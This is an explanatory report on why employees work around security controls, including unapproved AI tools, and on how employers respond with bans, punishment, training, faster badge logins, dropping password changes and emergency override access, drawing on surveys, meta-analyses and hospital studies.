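A useful test is whether the person would switch if the employer offered the same tool, or one just as good, under a proper contract. Someone who uses a public chatbot because the company has none would probably switch. Someone who already has access to an approved version but still uses the free one has a different reason, which may simply be that they don't know the approved version exists. None of the surveys included a direct question about whether employees would switch.

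In BlackFog's survey, 63 per cent said it was acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option, and 60 per cent said unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Many respondents therefore accepted both justifications, and providing an approved tool would remove only the first.

Convenience is more persuasive to people who worry little about the risks. Only 32 per cent of the respondents in Microsoft's survey were concerned about the privacy of the company or customer data they put into consumer AI tools. In terms of the earlier inequality, employees without this concern see little benefit in complying, so even a small inconvenience can outweigh it. Business managers may not see the risk either. In one study that Klotz and colleagues describe, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats from cloud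 services, but only four of ten business managers did.

*Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, found that the motive for shadow IT shifted from convenience to keeping the business running during the pandemic, and later to improving how organisations work. A tool adopted in an emergency may stay in use because colleagues have come to prefer it.

### Do bans work?

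In 2023, Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. To show that the ban worked, Samsung would need to know how many employees used such tools before and after it, including on their own phones.

That is difficult to measure, because a company that blocks a chatbot on its network will record fewer visits whether employees have stopped using it or moved to a personal device. Thomson Reuters, an information company, warns government agencies that outright bans tend to push shadow AI further out of view. This is plausible, since employees have more reason to hide a forbidden tool than a tolerated one, but it is a judgement about behaviour rather than a measurement.

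Canale and Soulis cite a model of workplace AI in which a ban left nearly as much risk as the baseline policy. Such a model can show that a ban will achieve little if enough people ignore it, but the modeller has to assume how many will, or estimate that from other evidence.

Evidence from older shadow IT is also indirect. Klotz and colleagues note that prohibitions may have limited effects, but they cite only one study. Ten of the 27 systems that Fürstenau and colleagues examined arose in organisations with strict IT policies, so strict rules don't prevent every shadow system. But the researchers looked only at organisations that had shadow systems, so stricter organisations might still have fewer of them.

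The survey of educators comes closest to a before-and-after result. Of the 107 who had received institutional warnings about shadow IT, 33 said they had changed their behaviour. Some stopped using particular apps, while others switched to safer ones, turned on an extra login check or shared less data. That 31 per cent is modest but not negligible, especially as a warning is weaker than a ban. However, the survey had no comparison group and would have missed anyone who never used shadow IT because of a warning.

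Wall Street firms had a clear rule and a legal reason for it, yet supervisors broke it for years. A written ban is unlikely to persuade junior staff whose managers message them on the forbidden app. Many of the people who were supposed to enforce this ban ignored it, so the fines don't show that a well-enforced ban would fail.

Whether a ban can work also depends on why people use the tool. An employee who just prefers a familiar chatbot can easily switch to an approved one, so a ban has a reasonable chance of working. If the employer offers no alternative, employees who obey must give up the help altogether, and they will be tempted to break the ban whenever they face a deadline. According to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, Britain's cybersecurity agency expects employees to keep adopting new AI services wherever security policies cannot meet business needs. The agency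 advises employers to aim to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it.

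## What predicts who breaks the rules and when

When a company bans chatbots, some employees obey the ban, some ignore it, and some break it only when a deadline is close. To explain these differences, some researchers compare people with one another, usually in a single survey. Others use diaries or repeated surveys to compare the same person's behavior on different days. The two methods don't always give the same answer, because what makes one employee more careless than a colleague may not be what makes either of them break a rule on a given day.

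### Differences between people

*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined the results of 25 studies of employees' compliance with security policy. It sorted 105 of the variables in those studies into 17 categories and calculated each category's average correlation with compliance. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where zero means no straight-line relationship and a negative number means that compliance tends to fall as the predictor rises.

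The strongest predictors of compliance were people's attitude to complying (a correlation of 0.571), their personal norms and ethics (0.543), and their beliefs about what others expect of them (0.536). The burden of complying, which the researchers call response cost, had a correlation of −0.331 with compliance. Perceived certainty of detection (0.411) predicted compliance much better than severity of punishment (0.111), and rewards had almost no relation to it (0.048). In 2019 the same researchers published a larger analysis of 95 papers, in which they concluded that poor theoretical framing had hampered much of this research.

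To see what such numbers mean in practice, imagine 1,000 employees split into two equal groups by how burdensome they find the rules. If burden had nothing to do with compliance, half of the more burdened group would be less compliant than the typical employee. If the two are related and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the size of the correlation, ignoring its sign. For burden this comes to 61 per cent, or about 304 of the 500 more burdened employees. For attitude it is 69 per cent, and for the severity of punishment 54 per cent. A manager who used burden to guess which employees were less compliant than average would therefore be wrong about 39 times in 100.

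A correlation measures how well a predictor distinguishes people who comply from people who don't, not how much compliance would change if the employer changed that factor. Suppose every doctor in a hospital finds a five-minute timeout equally infuriating, and some cover the sensor. Burden can't explain why one doctor does it and another doesn't, so its correlation with compliance there would be zero, yet removing the timeout might end the practice.

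The ranking also understates the effect of burden if burden works through attitude. An employee may dislike a rule because it is slow, and then disobey it because they dislike it. If burden affected compliance only in this way, its correlation with compliance would equal its correlation with attitude multiplied by 0.571, the correlation between attitude and compliance. A correlation of −0.58 between burden and attitude would then account for the entire −0.331 correlation between burden and compliance. Questionnaires also exaggerate how well attitude predicts compliance, because "complying is a good idea" and "I intend to comply" are nearly the same statement.

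The ranking of predictors is different for questions about a particular control. Of the 25 studies, 13 covered security policy in general and 12 covered something specific, such as keeping anti-virus software up to date. The correlation for other people's expectations was 0.631 in the general studies but only 0.198 in the specific ones, and the correlation for severity of punishment fell from 0.286 to 0.044. The correlation for burden hardly changed, at −0.317 and −0.371, so burden was a better predictor than other people's expectations for specific rules. One likely reason is that people can judge how much time a particular control takes, whereas when asked about "security policy" in general they mostly say whether they are good employees. But there were only six results on burden, so a few more studies could easily change the exact figures.

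All of these studies relied on self-reports. Most measured whether people intended to comply. Five measured what the researchers call actual compliance by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I comply with the policy". Cram and colleagues also left out studies of misuse and other violations. Their ranking therefore describes who says they comply or intend to, and the people who break rules may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

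A second meta-analysis, *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security*, used a stricter test, counting an effect as medium only if it was reliably at least 0.3. Attitude and the perceived usefulness of security met this threshold. Burden, the certainty of sanctions and the severity of sanctions were reliably above only 0.1, the threshold for a weak effect. The results for attitude are consistent across the two analyses, but the second gives less reason to think that the certainty of detection matters much more than the severity of punishment.

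### How jobs shape attitudes to security

Some differences in attitude come from the work people do. For *The Assumptions and Profiles Behind IT Security Behavior* (2017), Balozian and Leidner interviewed 30 people at a private American university, about half of whom worked in IT. The university took security seriously, with 43 pages of policies and guidelines on its website and a second login code for staff who connected to certain systems from off campus.

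Ten of the 30 doubted that a breach would seriously harm the university and did not think following the policies was always important. Six of these ten worked in IT. Their job was to find software for teaching and administration, and the university judged them on how many solutions they found and how quickly. When the security team rejected a product, these IT staff lost work they could have taken credit for. One project manager could not understand why the university had turned down a system that others used without trouble.

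The other four had fast-paced jobs in areas such as research and student recruitment. A department director whose request for an analytics system had failed had studied computer science and understood the explanation. "It's understandable, it's not justifiable," the director said. More technical training would probably not have helped, because the director objected to the decision itself.

A different group of four believed that a breach could damage the university but didn't think a break-in to their own computer or account would count as one. It might help to explain to them that an intruder could use their account to get into the university's systems.

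These interviews suggest that employees who are rewarded for output but get no credit for security may be the most inclined to work around rules. They don't show how often anyone did so. Balozian and Leidner also asked directly how security policies constrained people's work, which may have encouraged complaints.

### Good days and bad days

The same employee may follow a security rule one day and break it another. For *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 people working from home during the Covid-19 pandemic to report their stress and compliance with security policy every day for two working weeks. Over those ten days, 67 per cent reported failing to follow policy fully at least once. On average, people failed to comply in one of every 20 job tasks.

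When people knowingly broke a rule, 85 per cent of the time they did it to do their own job better, get something they needed or help others get their work done. They reported wanting to cause harm in only 3 per cent of breaches. About 18 per cent of breaches were meant to help a co-worker, which fits the earlier accounts of office staff and clinicians who lent each other logins.

The 85 per cent estimate for workarounds is probably a little too high, because "to get something I needed" could include private needs. The 3 per cent estimate for malicious breaches may be too low, since anyone trying to damage their employer had good reason not to admit it in a survey. Even if the true share were several times higher, most deliberate violations would still be non-malicious.

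Violations also seem to have been unevenly spread. If everyone had completed five tasks a day, or 50 over the fortnight, with the same one-in-20 chance of breaking a rule each time, about 8 per cent of participants (0.95⁵⁰) would be expected to report no violations. In fact, 33 per cent reported none. They may have been more careful, or violations may have clustered on difficult days that some participants didn't have. This inference depends on what people counted as a task. With only two tasks a day, 36 per cent would be expected to report no violations, which is close to the observed share and would not suggest an uneven spread.

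### Separating the person from the day

Researchers use a multilevel model to distinguish differences between people from changes in the same person. In a simplified form,

*V* = *a* + *bM* + *w*(*S* − *M*) + *u* + *e*

Here *V* is the number of violations a person reports on a given day, *S* is their stress that day, and *M* is their average stress over the whole study. The baseline *a* is the same for everyone. The coefficient *b* shows whether people who are more stressed in general break more rules, while *w* shows whether a person breaks more rules on days when they are more stressed than usual. The term *u* covers all other differences between people, and *e* covers everything else about the day.

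Suppose Ana's stress averages 2 out of 5 and Ben's averages 4. Ana breaks one rule a day and Ben breaks three, and neither breaks more on stressful days. Then *b* is 1 and *w* is 0. A single survey would show that more stressed employees break more rules, and the employer might try to make Ben's days less stressful. That wouldn't help in the short run, because Ben breaks three rules on easy days too.

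Now suppose that both usually break one rule a day, and each breaks one more on days when their stress is a point above their own average. Then *b* is 0 and *w* is 1. A single survey could easily miss this pattern, because Ben, who is usually more stressed, breaks no more rules than Ana overall. But a less stressful day would now lead either of them to break fewer rules.

Comparing the same person at different times removes the influence of anything that stays the same throughout the study, such as the person's honesty, employer or habit of giving flattering answers. In *Cognitive‐affective drivers of employees' daily compliance with information security policies*, D'Arcy and Lowry (2019) used a multilevel design to study beliefs and moods together.

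Posey and Shoss (2023), in *Employees as a Source of Security Issues in Times of Change*, analysed the daily answers of 333 people working from home to find out which kinds of stress predicted security violations. When security requirements competed with someone's work more than usual for that person, they later committed more violations. Worries about monitoring and loss of privacy had a similar association, but it was only marginally significant. Monitoring that makes detection more likely may therefore also add to the stress that leads people to break rules.

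People also reported more violations when family life interfered with work, but not when work interfered with family life. The first finding is fragile, because the association became negative when Posey and Shoss tried a second statistical model. The results for security demands and monitoring persisted. The study's strongest evidence is therefore about security demands, the stressor most closely related to the burden of complying.

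### Fear and fatigue

A person may also break rules because security frightens or exhausts them. Temple University's *How fear shapes cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) describes a forthcoming study by D'Arcy, Cram and Benlian, who surveyed 553 full-time employees in the United States and Canada twice a week for eight weeks. Their fear of security threats varied from week to week, depending on what they had experienced. When employees became too afraid, they tended either to put security out of their minds or to use workarounds, such as uploading company files to an unapproved cloud service.

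This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues, in which people who saw threats as more serious were more likely to comply (0.336). But someone can regard a threat as serious without being frightened by it, and the meta-analysis compared people with each other, while the newer study followed changes in each person. Moderate concern may encourage people to follow rules, while a burst of alarming warnings may make them want to stop thinking about the subject.

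Fear subsided when employees believed that their leaders valued security. About a quarter of the study's 750 initial participants dropped out. That is normal for a study with 16 surveys, but the most overloaded employees may have left first. If so, the results could understate how often people respond to fear by avoiding security altogether.

Findings about security fatigue can depend on whether a study follows the same people over time. *Now and Later?* (2026) reports three surveys of the same workers over seven months. Four relationships were statistically significant in the first survey, but only two remained significant when the researchers followed people over time. The other two may have reflected lasting differences between people, or they may have been real but too weak to detect with only three surveys per person. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Idiographic Approach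 to Fatigue in Cybersecurity Behavior*, proposed another study that would track each person's fatigue at several points in time.

### How people justify breaking a rule

Neutralisation is a justification, such as "nobody is harmed", that lets people break a rule they accept. The idea comes from criminology. Siponen and Vance applied it to security policy in 2010 and tested it alongside the threat of sanctions, until then the more common explanation.

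TU Darmstadt's *Fridays bring the frivolity* gives two typical justifications for breaking security rules, "Nothing will happen" and "Our IT specialists don't adhere to them either". The first denies that breaking the rule does any harm, and the second blames the people who enforce it. Other justifications appeal to necessity (there was no other way to meet the deadline), loyalty (a teammate needed help) or past good behaviour (I nearly always follow the rules).

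Some of these justifications are true. If a questionnaire asked whether it is acceptable to break a rule when work would otherwise stop, the office worker who waited four months for access would say yes, and so might someone who only wanted to save a minute. Both answers would count as neutralisation, although only the second person would be making an excuse.

Earlier studies had found that people who more often justify breaking security rules tend to comply less. Cram, D'Arcy and Benlian tested whether the same pattern held within one person over time. They questioned 108 office workers every Monday, Wednesday and Friday for four weeks, collecting 12 observations per person and 1,296 in total. Their results supported the idea that a person's compliance changes as their use of these justifications changes.

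Some people tended to disregard security rules more towards the end of the working day and as the week went on. A compliance budget could explain this, but so could tiredness or Friday deadlines. Because only some people showed the pattern, an office-wide average could be misleading. A multilevel model can account for these differences by giving each person their own value of *w*.

Employees may also justify a violation after committing it. Someone who emails a restricted file in a hurry may decide only later that nobody was harmed. A survey that evening would record both the violation and the excuse, and the excuse would appear to have led to the violation.

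D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) connected these justifications with the burden of security. They studied security-related stress, which comes from security requirements that are too demanding, complicated or uncertain. In their account, this stress leads people to disengage morally, meaning that they stop applying their usual standards to their own conduct, and this makes them more likely to break the rules. An employee who has to learn a new encryption procedure every few months might first resent it and then decide that it doesn't really count.

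If that account is right, burden gives people a reason to want a way round the rule and neutralisation makes it easier for them to live with taking it, so the two explanations are compatible. If an employer argued against the excuse but left the procedure alone, employees might soon think of another excuse. Rankings of predictors are also hard to interpret, because a survey may measure the same resentment as burden, attitude and neutralisation. Moody, Siponen and Pahnila (2018), in *Toward a Unified Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, compared the main theories and tried to combine them into one.

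### The evidence for each predictor

The correlations in this table come from the 2017 meta-analysis. The third column gives the number of results behind each one.

| Predictor | Correlation with compliance | Results | Other evidence | Observed or self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of complying | −0.331 | 6 | Posey and Shoss found more violations after security made unusually heavy demands | Self-reported |
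| Time pressure | Not included | – | Hospital staff cleaned their hands less often when they were very busy | Observed, but for a hygiene rule |
| Colleagues' conduct | 0.536 (what others expect) | 10 | Clinicians at a Dutch hospital copied colleagues' workarounds | Correlation self-reported; hospital study partly observed |
| Manager's stance | 0.470 (top management's commitment) | 3 | Temple University reports that fear subsided when leaders seemed to value security | Self-reported |
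| Perceived risk | 0.336 (seriousness of threat); 0.178 (vulnerability) | 8; 10 | Too much fear led to avoidance and workarounds | Self-reported |
| Certainty of detection | 0.411 | 7 | Worries about monitoring may increase violations | Self-reported |
| Severity of punishment | 0.111 | 6 | Almost no relation in studies of specific rules | Self-reported |

Some of these measures are only approximate. What people think their colleagues expect may differ from what those colleagues do. Everyone in the team that taught a newcomer to get attachments past the email filter could have agreed that the company expected them not to bypass it. The commitment of top management is also different from the stance of the line manager employees take their questions to, and the high figure for management commitment rests on just three results.

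No row in the table combines a large sample, a real security rule and a record of what people did. This gap matters most for the evidence on punishment and detection, because employees who want to look responsible may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they obey a rule only because somebody is watching.

Another difficulty is that "compliance" depends on the employer's policy. Cram and D'Arcy (2023), in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree?*, warn that focusing on policy compliance could lead researchers to inaccurate conclusions. Suppose employees at two companies each send a client list through the same file-sharing service, for the same reason and with the same risk. If only one company forbids this, only its employee has violated a policy. A survey that combined the two companies would measure differences in policy as well as conduct.

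### Does burden cause violations?

There is little doubt why people break a rule that is impossible to follow. It is harder to tell whether burden causes violations when people could comply but find it slow or annoying, because other explanations would produce the same correlation between burden and violations.

Some people may dislike rules in general. They would describe security as burdensome and also break more of the rules, even if the burden itself had no effect. This could explain much of the −0.331 in the meta-analysis. It explains the daily results poorly, because a lasting dislike of rules can't account for the same person breaking more of them after some days than after others.

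People might also break a rule first and then complain about it to excuse themselves. The daily study provides some evidence against this as well, since the heavier demands came before the increase in violations. But two weeks of diary entries can't rule it out, because an employee who expected to miss a deadline on Thursday might already have been blaming the security rules on Wednesday.

A bad mood is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who has had an unpleasant day may rate every demand as heavier and also remember more of their own failings. Because the same person gives both answers, often within a few minutes, the answers could rise and fall together even if the person's work and conduct had not changed.

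Deadlines are only partly a rival explanation to burdensome security controls, because they make each login more burdensome. An employee who would otherwise have put up with the login works around it to meet the deadline, so the employer could prevent the violation by changing either the deadline or the login.

Laboratory research gives some support to the idea that strain leads to violations. Ormond, Warkentin and Crossler (2019), in *Integrating Cognition with an Affective Lens to Better Understand Information Security Policy Compliance*, found that people who were frustrated by work tasks developed negative feelings and broke security policies. The negative feelings were stronger when people thought the organisation was unjust. But the frustration came from the work, so the study is weaker evidence about burdensome security controls. It also suggests that an employer with well-designed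 controls could still see violations if the work was frustrating.

Diary and laboratory evidence makes it likely that burden causes some violations, but it doesn't establish how many. Researchers could get a better estimate by measuring burden and conduct without relying on people's own reports. A hospital's computer system could record how often each clinician had to log in and how long they waited. It could also flag accounts in use on two wards at once, a sign of sharing, though it would miss people who share a session at one computer.

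A hospital could also randomly choose which wards get a ten-minute timeout and which keep a five-minute one. With enough wards, differences in personality, mood and deadlines should roughly balance out between the two groups. An account in use on two wards at once is a sign of sharing. If this happened less often on the wards with the longer timeout, the burden of logging in must have caused some of the sharing. If clinicians on those wards complained less but shared just as much, the hospital would have to look for another cause, such as trainees who still had no accounts.

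## What happens when employers punish, train or redesign

An employer that finds staff working around a security control can punish them, train them or redesign the control. In the earlier inequality, *B* + *pF* ≥ *c* + *E*, punishment raises the expected penalty (*pF*), training raises the benefit staff see in complying (*B*), and redesign reduces the effort a request takes (*c*). Redesign also slows the growth of *E*, the effort already spent, so it may make staff more likely to comply with other controls.

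### Punishment

Punishment makes most sense when a violation serves no work purpose. A hospital that dismisses employees for looking up a famous patient's records doesn't stop anyone from treating patients, because those employees didn't need the records to do their jobs.

Workarounds are harder to punish, partly because so many people use them. Monitoring is expensive, and Kirlappos and colleagues argue that an employer would have to discipline an unmanageable number of people. At the energy company, 53 per cent of interviewees said they had put sensitive data on personal memory sticks. The same share of a 1,000-person workforce would mean 530 disciplinary cases, which would take one person more than a year to handle if each took four hours.

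When an employer can investigate only a limited number of cases, each violator's chance of being caught falls as violations spread. If it can investigate 50 people a year, each violator has a 50 per cent chance of being investigated when 100 people break the rule, but only a 10 per cent chance when 500 do. Punishment is therefore better at keeping violations rare than at reducing them once they are common. In the surveys described earlier, the severity of penalties had little relation to compliance, so harsher penalties may not make up for the lower chance of being caught.

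Punishment can also lead staff to hide their workarounds. In its 2023 guidance *Shadow IT*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that if employers blame or punish staff, other employees will be reluctant to reveal their own unapproved practices. The warning is plausible, though it is advice rather than a measurement. An employee who loses a forbidden memory stick has a reason not to report it, and not reporting it delays any attempt to limit the damage. If reported violations fall after a crackdown, people may be complying more or hiding their violations better.

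If a rule is impossible to follow, as it was for the newcomer who waited four months for an account, punishment can't make people comply.

### Training

Training should help people who don't understand a risk, and the best evidence that it does comes from simulated phishing. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on a year of these tests, in which employees received immediate feedback. Their susceptibility fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce but accounted for about 25 per cent of successful phishing. That is at least three times the rate per person among established staff, which suggests that experience or training matters.

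Hiring and holidays also affected the monthly results. In the summer, about a quarter of staff were on leave in any given week, and many emails went unread. The researchers assigned employees to groups at random and modelled each month separately, which reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises earlier field experiments. In one, Jansson and von Solms sent simulated phishing to all 25,579 email users at a South African institution over two weeks. Of those who responded unsafely in the first week, 976 did not in the second. Some of them might have ignored the second message even without training, perhaps because they were busy that day. In another, with 355 university students and staff, Jensen and colleagues found that mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about a message, worked better than more training in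 rules.

Phishing tests measure whether people are fooled, so they provide little evidence about whether training reduces workarounds. If a doctor covers a workstation's sensor with a cup to avoid logging in again, a lesson about unattended computers won't make logging in any faster.

Training staff on a burdensome control can also turn them against security in general. According to Kirlappos and colleagues, the frustration leads staff to dismiss other security messages, including those about controls that are easy to follow.

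*By revisiting security training through economics principles*, a post on Bentham's Gaze by a researcher at University College London, points out that employees often have to find time for training and justify it to their managers themselves. The post recommends that security teams negotiate paid training time with human resources and tell employees exactly what a secure behaviour involves. Before asking staff to update their software, for example, the security team could test the update on similar machines and explain what will change.

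Communication does influence some people. In the study of shadow security, 56 of the 118 interviewees said communication was the main reason they behaved securely, and 21 said knowing about past incidents made them more aware of the need for security. These are self-reports, but they are a reason to keep training short and specific rather than abandon it.

### Faster logins in hospitals

Hospitals have produced before-and-after data on redesign. In December 2010, the University of Michigan's health system connected badge readers to about 120 computers in a birthing centre and an obstetrics clinic. Staff typed a password the first time they used a computer each day. For the next four hours, they could log in to the same computer by holding their badge near the reader, and lock it by doing so again.

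Fontaine, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a proximity card authentication system for health care settings*, surveyed staff five months before the change and three months after it:

| What staff reported | Before (71 replies) | After (33 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| They had used a computer under someone else's login | 34% | 6% |
| Someone else had used a computer under their login | 31% | 6% |
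| Logging in was somewhat or very fast | 38% | 76% |
| They disliked having to log in repeatedly | 59% | 12% |

Login sharing appears to have fallen by about four-fifths, but the two surveys covered different periods. The first set no time limit, while the second asked only about the three months since the badge readers arrived. If each person had a 10 per cent chance of using someone else's login in any three months, 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴) would have done so at least once in a year, which matches the first survey. The second survey would then be expected to find about three such people among 33 even if the badges had changed nothing, and it found two.

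This calculation assumes that past borrowers are no more likely than anyone else to borrow again. If the same people used other people's logins every week, they would still have shown up in answers to a three-month question, and most of the fall would be real. Staff comments give some support to this. One wrote that fewer people were charting under someone else's login, and another reported being more likely to sign out now.

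Even with the badges, staff still had to type a password for the obstetrics program, which they opened at almost every login. One respondent had tried the badge once a shift and never got it to work. Even so, the health system later approved 4,000 readers at about $80 each, or $320,000 before training and installation.

In *Clinician Time Savings and Financial Value of Workstation Single Sign-On*, Gellert, Johnston and colleagues (2025) timed logins with stopwatches instead of relying on staff's memory. They studied 55 British and Irish hospitals with badge readers and single sign-on, which lets one login open several programs. The average time to log in to a computer's desktop fell by 60.5 per cent, with reductions ranging from 11.6 to 91.6 per cent.

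Some of these results warrant caution. Thirty-five of the hospitals, all in the Glasgow area, already had the system, so the researchers used computers without it to represent conditions before installation. Four of the authors work for or advise Imprivata, which sells the system. The paper also reports a saving of 316 hours per clinician per year, but its totals (3,342,253 hours for 43,856 clinicians) give about 76.

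Even 76 hours is probably too high, because clinicians commonly shared logins and avoided logging out, while the estimate assumes they had logged in properly every time. A clinician who used to work in a colleague's open session saves little time by tapping a badge. Badges make obeying the rule almost as easy as breaking it, but the study measured time saved, not how much login sharing fell.

A medical group in Wisconsin introduced similar technology. Bain (2017), in *How Physicians Can Save 56 Hours Per Year*, reports that daily manual logins per clinician fell from 125 to two, saving an estimated 17 minutes a day. The figure of 125 is uncertain because Bain also gives 81 logins and 24 mistyped attempts, which total 105 and would reduce the saving to about 15 minutes.

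Faster logins don't remove other causes of sharing, such as trainees having no account or residents having too few permissions. In the Michigan system, someone who found a lost badge could also have used it for up to four hours on any computer where its owner had already typed a password.

Redesign doesn't always require new technology. Nineteen of the 118 interviewees told Kirlappos and colleagues that they behaved securely when security was part of another process or took little effort. One described a new wing without fixed desks, where staff couldn't leave papers out overnight because they didn't know who would use the desk the next day.

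### The end of routine password changes

Sometimes the best redesign is to remove a control. Employers introduced regular password changes so that a stolen password would eventually stop working. At the Wisconsin group, clinicians had to change their passwords every 90 days, and they mistyped them more often in the days and weeks after each change.

In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised organisations not to require routine password changes. In 2025, it replaced that edition of its guidelines with *Authentication and Authenticator Management*. Organisations that follow the new edition must not make people change passwords periodically, but they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

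Under a 90-day rule, a password stolen at a random moment stays valid for another 45 days on average. That limits the damage only if the thief can't guess the next password. In answers to questions about the 2017 edition, NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often make a small, predictable change such as increasing a number. A thief who stole "Summer01" from the office worker described earlier would probably try "Summer02" next.

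NIST's *Strength of Passwords* attributes guessable passwords to people's limited ability to memorise complex, arbitrary secrets. In *Changes in Password Best Practices*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the old password rules failed attempts to fix the user and recommends letting people use password managers.

When an employer stops requiring routine password changes, a thief who steals a strong password unnoticed can keep using it indefinitely. The employer therefore needs to look for signs of theft, such as a login from an unexpected country. NIST's guidelines cover people's access to government systems, so private employers don't have to follow them. NIST's reasoning is based on how people choose passwords, so employers would need to measure separately whether dropping the rule makes staff write down fewer passwords or comply more readily with other controls.

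### Emergency override access

Some controls have to stay in place but allow exceptions in an emergency. Emergency override access, often called "break-glass" access, lets any clinician open a record outside their usual permissions, but somebody reviews every use afterwards.

Suppose a doctor needs the record of an unconscious patient on another service. The system warns that the record is restricted and asks for a reason. The record opens as soon as the doctor gives one. The system then sends the doctor's name, the time and the reason to a reviewer, who checks whether the doctor was involved in the patient's care. If not, the reviewer asks the doctor to explain.

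This lets the doctor follow the rule without delaying treatment, so there is no need to borrow a login. It also leaves the right name in the record, which a borrowed login would not. The NCSC recommends a similar approach for IT in general, with quick, controlled access to services outside the normal range and tighter control later if needed.

An override is less suitable when the harm is irreversible. If an employee uses one to read a neighbour's psychiatric history, a reviewer can discipline the employee afterwards but can't restore the neighbour's privacy.

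The review can also become a formality if staff use the override too often. A hospital with 1,000 overrides a month would need about 83 hours to review them at five minutes each. If the reviewer checked only one in ten at random, an employee who snooped once would have a 10 per cent chance of being checked, and one who snooped five times would have a 41 per cent chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). The reasons staff enter may not help the reviewer much either if most staff give the same one, as nurses did when they overrode barcode checks.

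If residents use overrides every time they change service, their normal permissions are probably too narrow. Widening those permissions would leave the reviewer with fewer cases to check, and those cases would be more suspicious.

### Learning from workarounds

Kirlappos and colleagues propose treating shadow security as a guide to where controls need to change. They recommend that employers make compliance less burdensome, involve staff in designing controls, measure the effects of those controls once they are in place, and train managers to give consistent advice.

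At the multinational, staff taught each other to get attachments past the email filter by changing the file extension. Under these recommendations, the security team would first find out which files people needed and who sent them. It would then work with those employees on a safe way to receive the files, explain the method to team managers, and check after a few months whether employees were using it.

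In 2014, Kirlappos and colleagues were still negotiating with organisations to try out controls based on shadow security, so their paper proposes a method but reports no results from it. The interviews show that staff can describe where security obstructs them but are less reliable judges of what should replace it. An example is the employee who relied on deleting files from a memory stick.

In September 2026, NCSC gave similar advice about shadow AI. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the agency's David Chismon as saying that organisations can't hope to block every AI tool and should instead talk openly with staff about the tools they want and set clear limits on their use. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the agency thinks a simple ban is unlikely to work because staff often turn to unapproved tools when the approved ones don't meet their needs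 or the policy is unclear or too restrictive. It advises security teams to find out why people use these tools and provide approved alternatives where appropriate.

In the advice ITPro quotes, NCSC recommends that people think carefully about which AI service they use before sharing work data, not that they stop using AI. This is milder than the call for a crackdown that ITPro describes.

This remedy is based on the agency's judgement, and many people in Microsoft's survey used consumer tools because they were familiar, so they may not switch to approved alternatives. NCSC also warns that an attacker who takes over an AI agent could gain all of the agent's data and privileges. An employer might therefore reasonably tolerate an unapproved chatbot for drafting routine emails but not an unapproved agent with access to the customer database.

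Employees may be less willing to talk openly about using AI than about using memory sticks. *Manage unapproved AI use*, guidance from the Australian government, notes that some people see using AI as cheating or worry about looking lazy or less capable. Even if the security team promised not to punish anyone, they would still worry about what their managers and colleagues will think.

### The case for strict controls

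An employer that relaxes every unpopular rule could end up with too little security. Some breaches are so rare that employees learn almost nothing from experience about the value of preventing them.

Suppose a login step takes each of 5,000 employees two minutes a day. Over 220 working days, at £30 an hour, it costs the company £1.1 million a year. If the step reduces the annual chance of a £200 million breach from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of £1.6 million a year and is worth keeping. But even without the step, the company would have a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without such a breach, so most employees who ignored the step for a decade would conclude that it was pointless.

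Employees also see only part of the risk. A doctor who lends a login knows the colleague and the patient, but may not know that criminals are currently attacking hospitals with stolen accounts. Kirlappos and colleagues, who are sympathetic to shadow security, warn that it can create a false sense of safety because neither staff nor their managers are security experts. The NCSC says that an organisation with shadow IT doesn't know whether the risk is critical or nonexistent.

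One person's exception can affect everyone else. If an intruder needs only one weak account, 90 per cent compliance among 5,000 employees still leaves 500 possible ways in. Widespread violations also make attacks harder to notice. When half a department shares logins, an account in use in two places at once no longer looks suspicious.

Exceptions can also become normal. A manager might let one person share a login during an emergency, then allow it again in a busy week. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that once a team adopts an insecure habit, its members may resist attempts to change it. Medical students' growing tolerance of opening other patients' records is consistent with this.

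These are good reasons to keep some strict controls, but they don't show that a control has to be burdensome. A badge login takes less effort than a shared password and can identify each user more reliably. If staff routinely bypass a strict control, it wastes time and causes resentment without giving the employer the intended protection.

A company can block all memory sticks in software, and the block will work on its computers however much staff dislike it. The claim by Kirlappos and colleagues that security "solutions that are not usable will not work as intended, period" is therefore too strong. They accept in the same paper that rigid technical controls may prevent shadow security while alienating staff. Alienating staff may be justified to protect a system that could endanger thousands of people, but it is harder to justify for the staff canteen's booking page.

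### How to judge a control

An employer can use the following procedure to decide whether to remove, redesign or enforce a control:

1. Identify the harm the control should prevent, and check whether it does so given how people actually behave. If it doesn't, remove it. Routine password changes usually fail this test.
2. Ask whether a willing employee with enough time could comply. If not, provide the missing account, storage or permission, or allow a reviewed override. Don't punish anyone for the violation in the meantime.
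3. Measure the burden. Time the control, count how often people face it, and ask staff how they get round it, with a credible promise not to use the answers against them.
4. Look for a design that gives at least the same protection for less effort. Try it with some teams and compare them with others, asking both groups about the same length of time.
5. If no such design exists, compare the remaining burden with the loss the control is likely to prevent. Include people who know the threat and people who do the work, because neither group can judge both sides alone. Remove the control if the burden is greater.
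6. If the control is worth keeping, explain why, allow paid time for it and enforce it on managers first. Give every exception an owner and an end date. If people keep renewing the same exception, return to the second step.

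## Engineers and the approval prompts of AI coding agents

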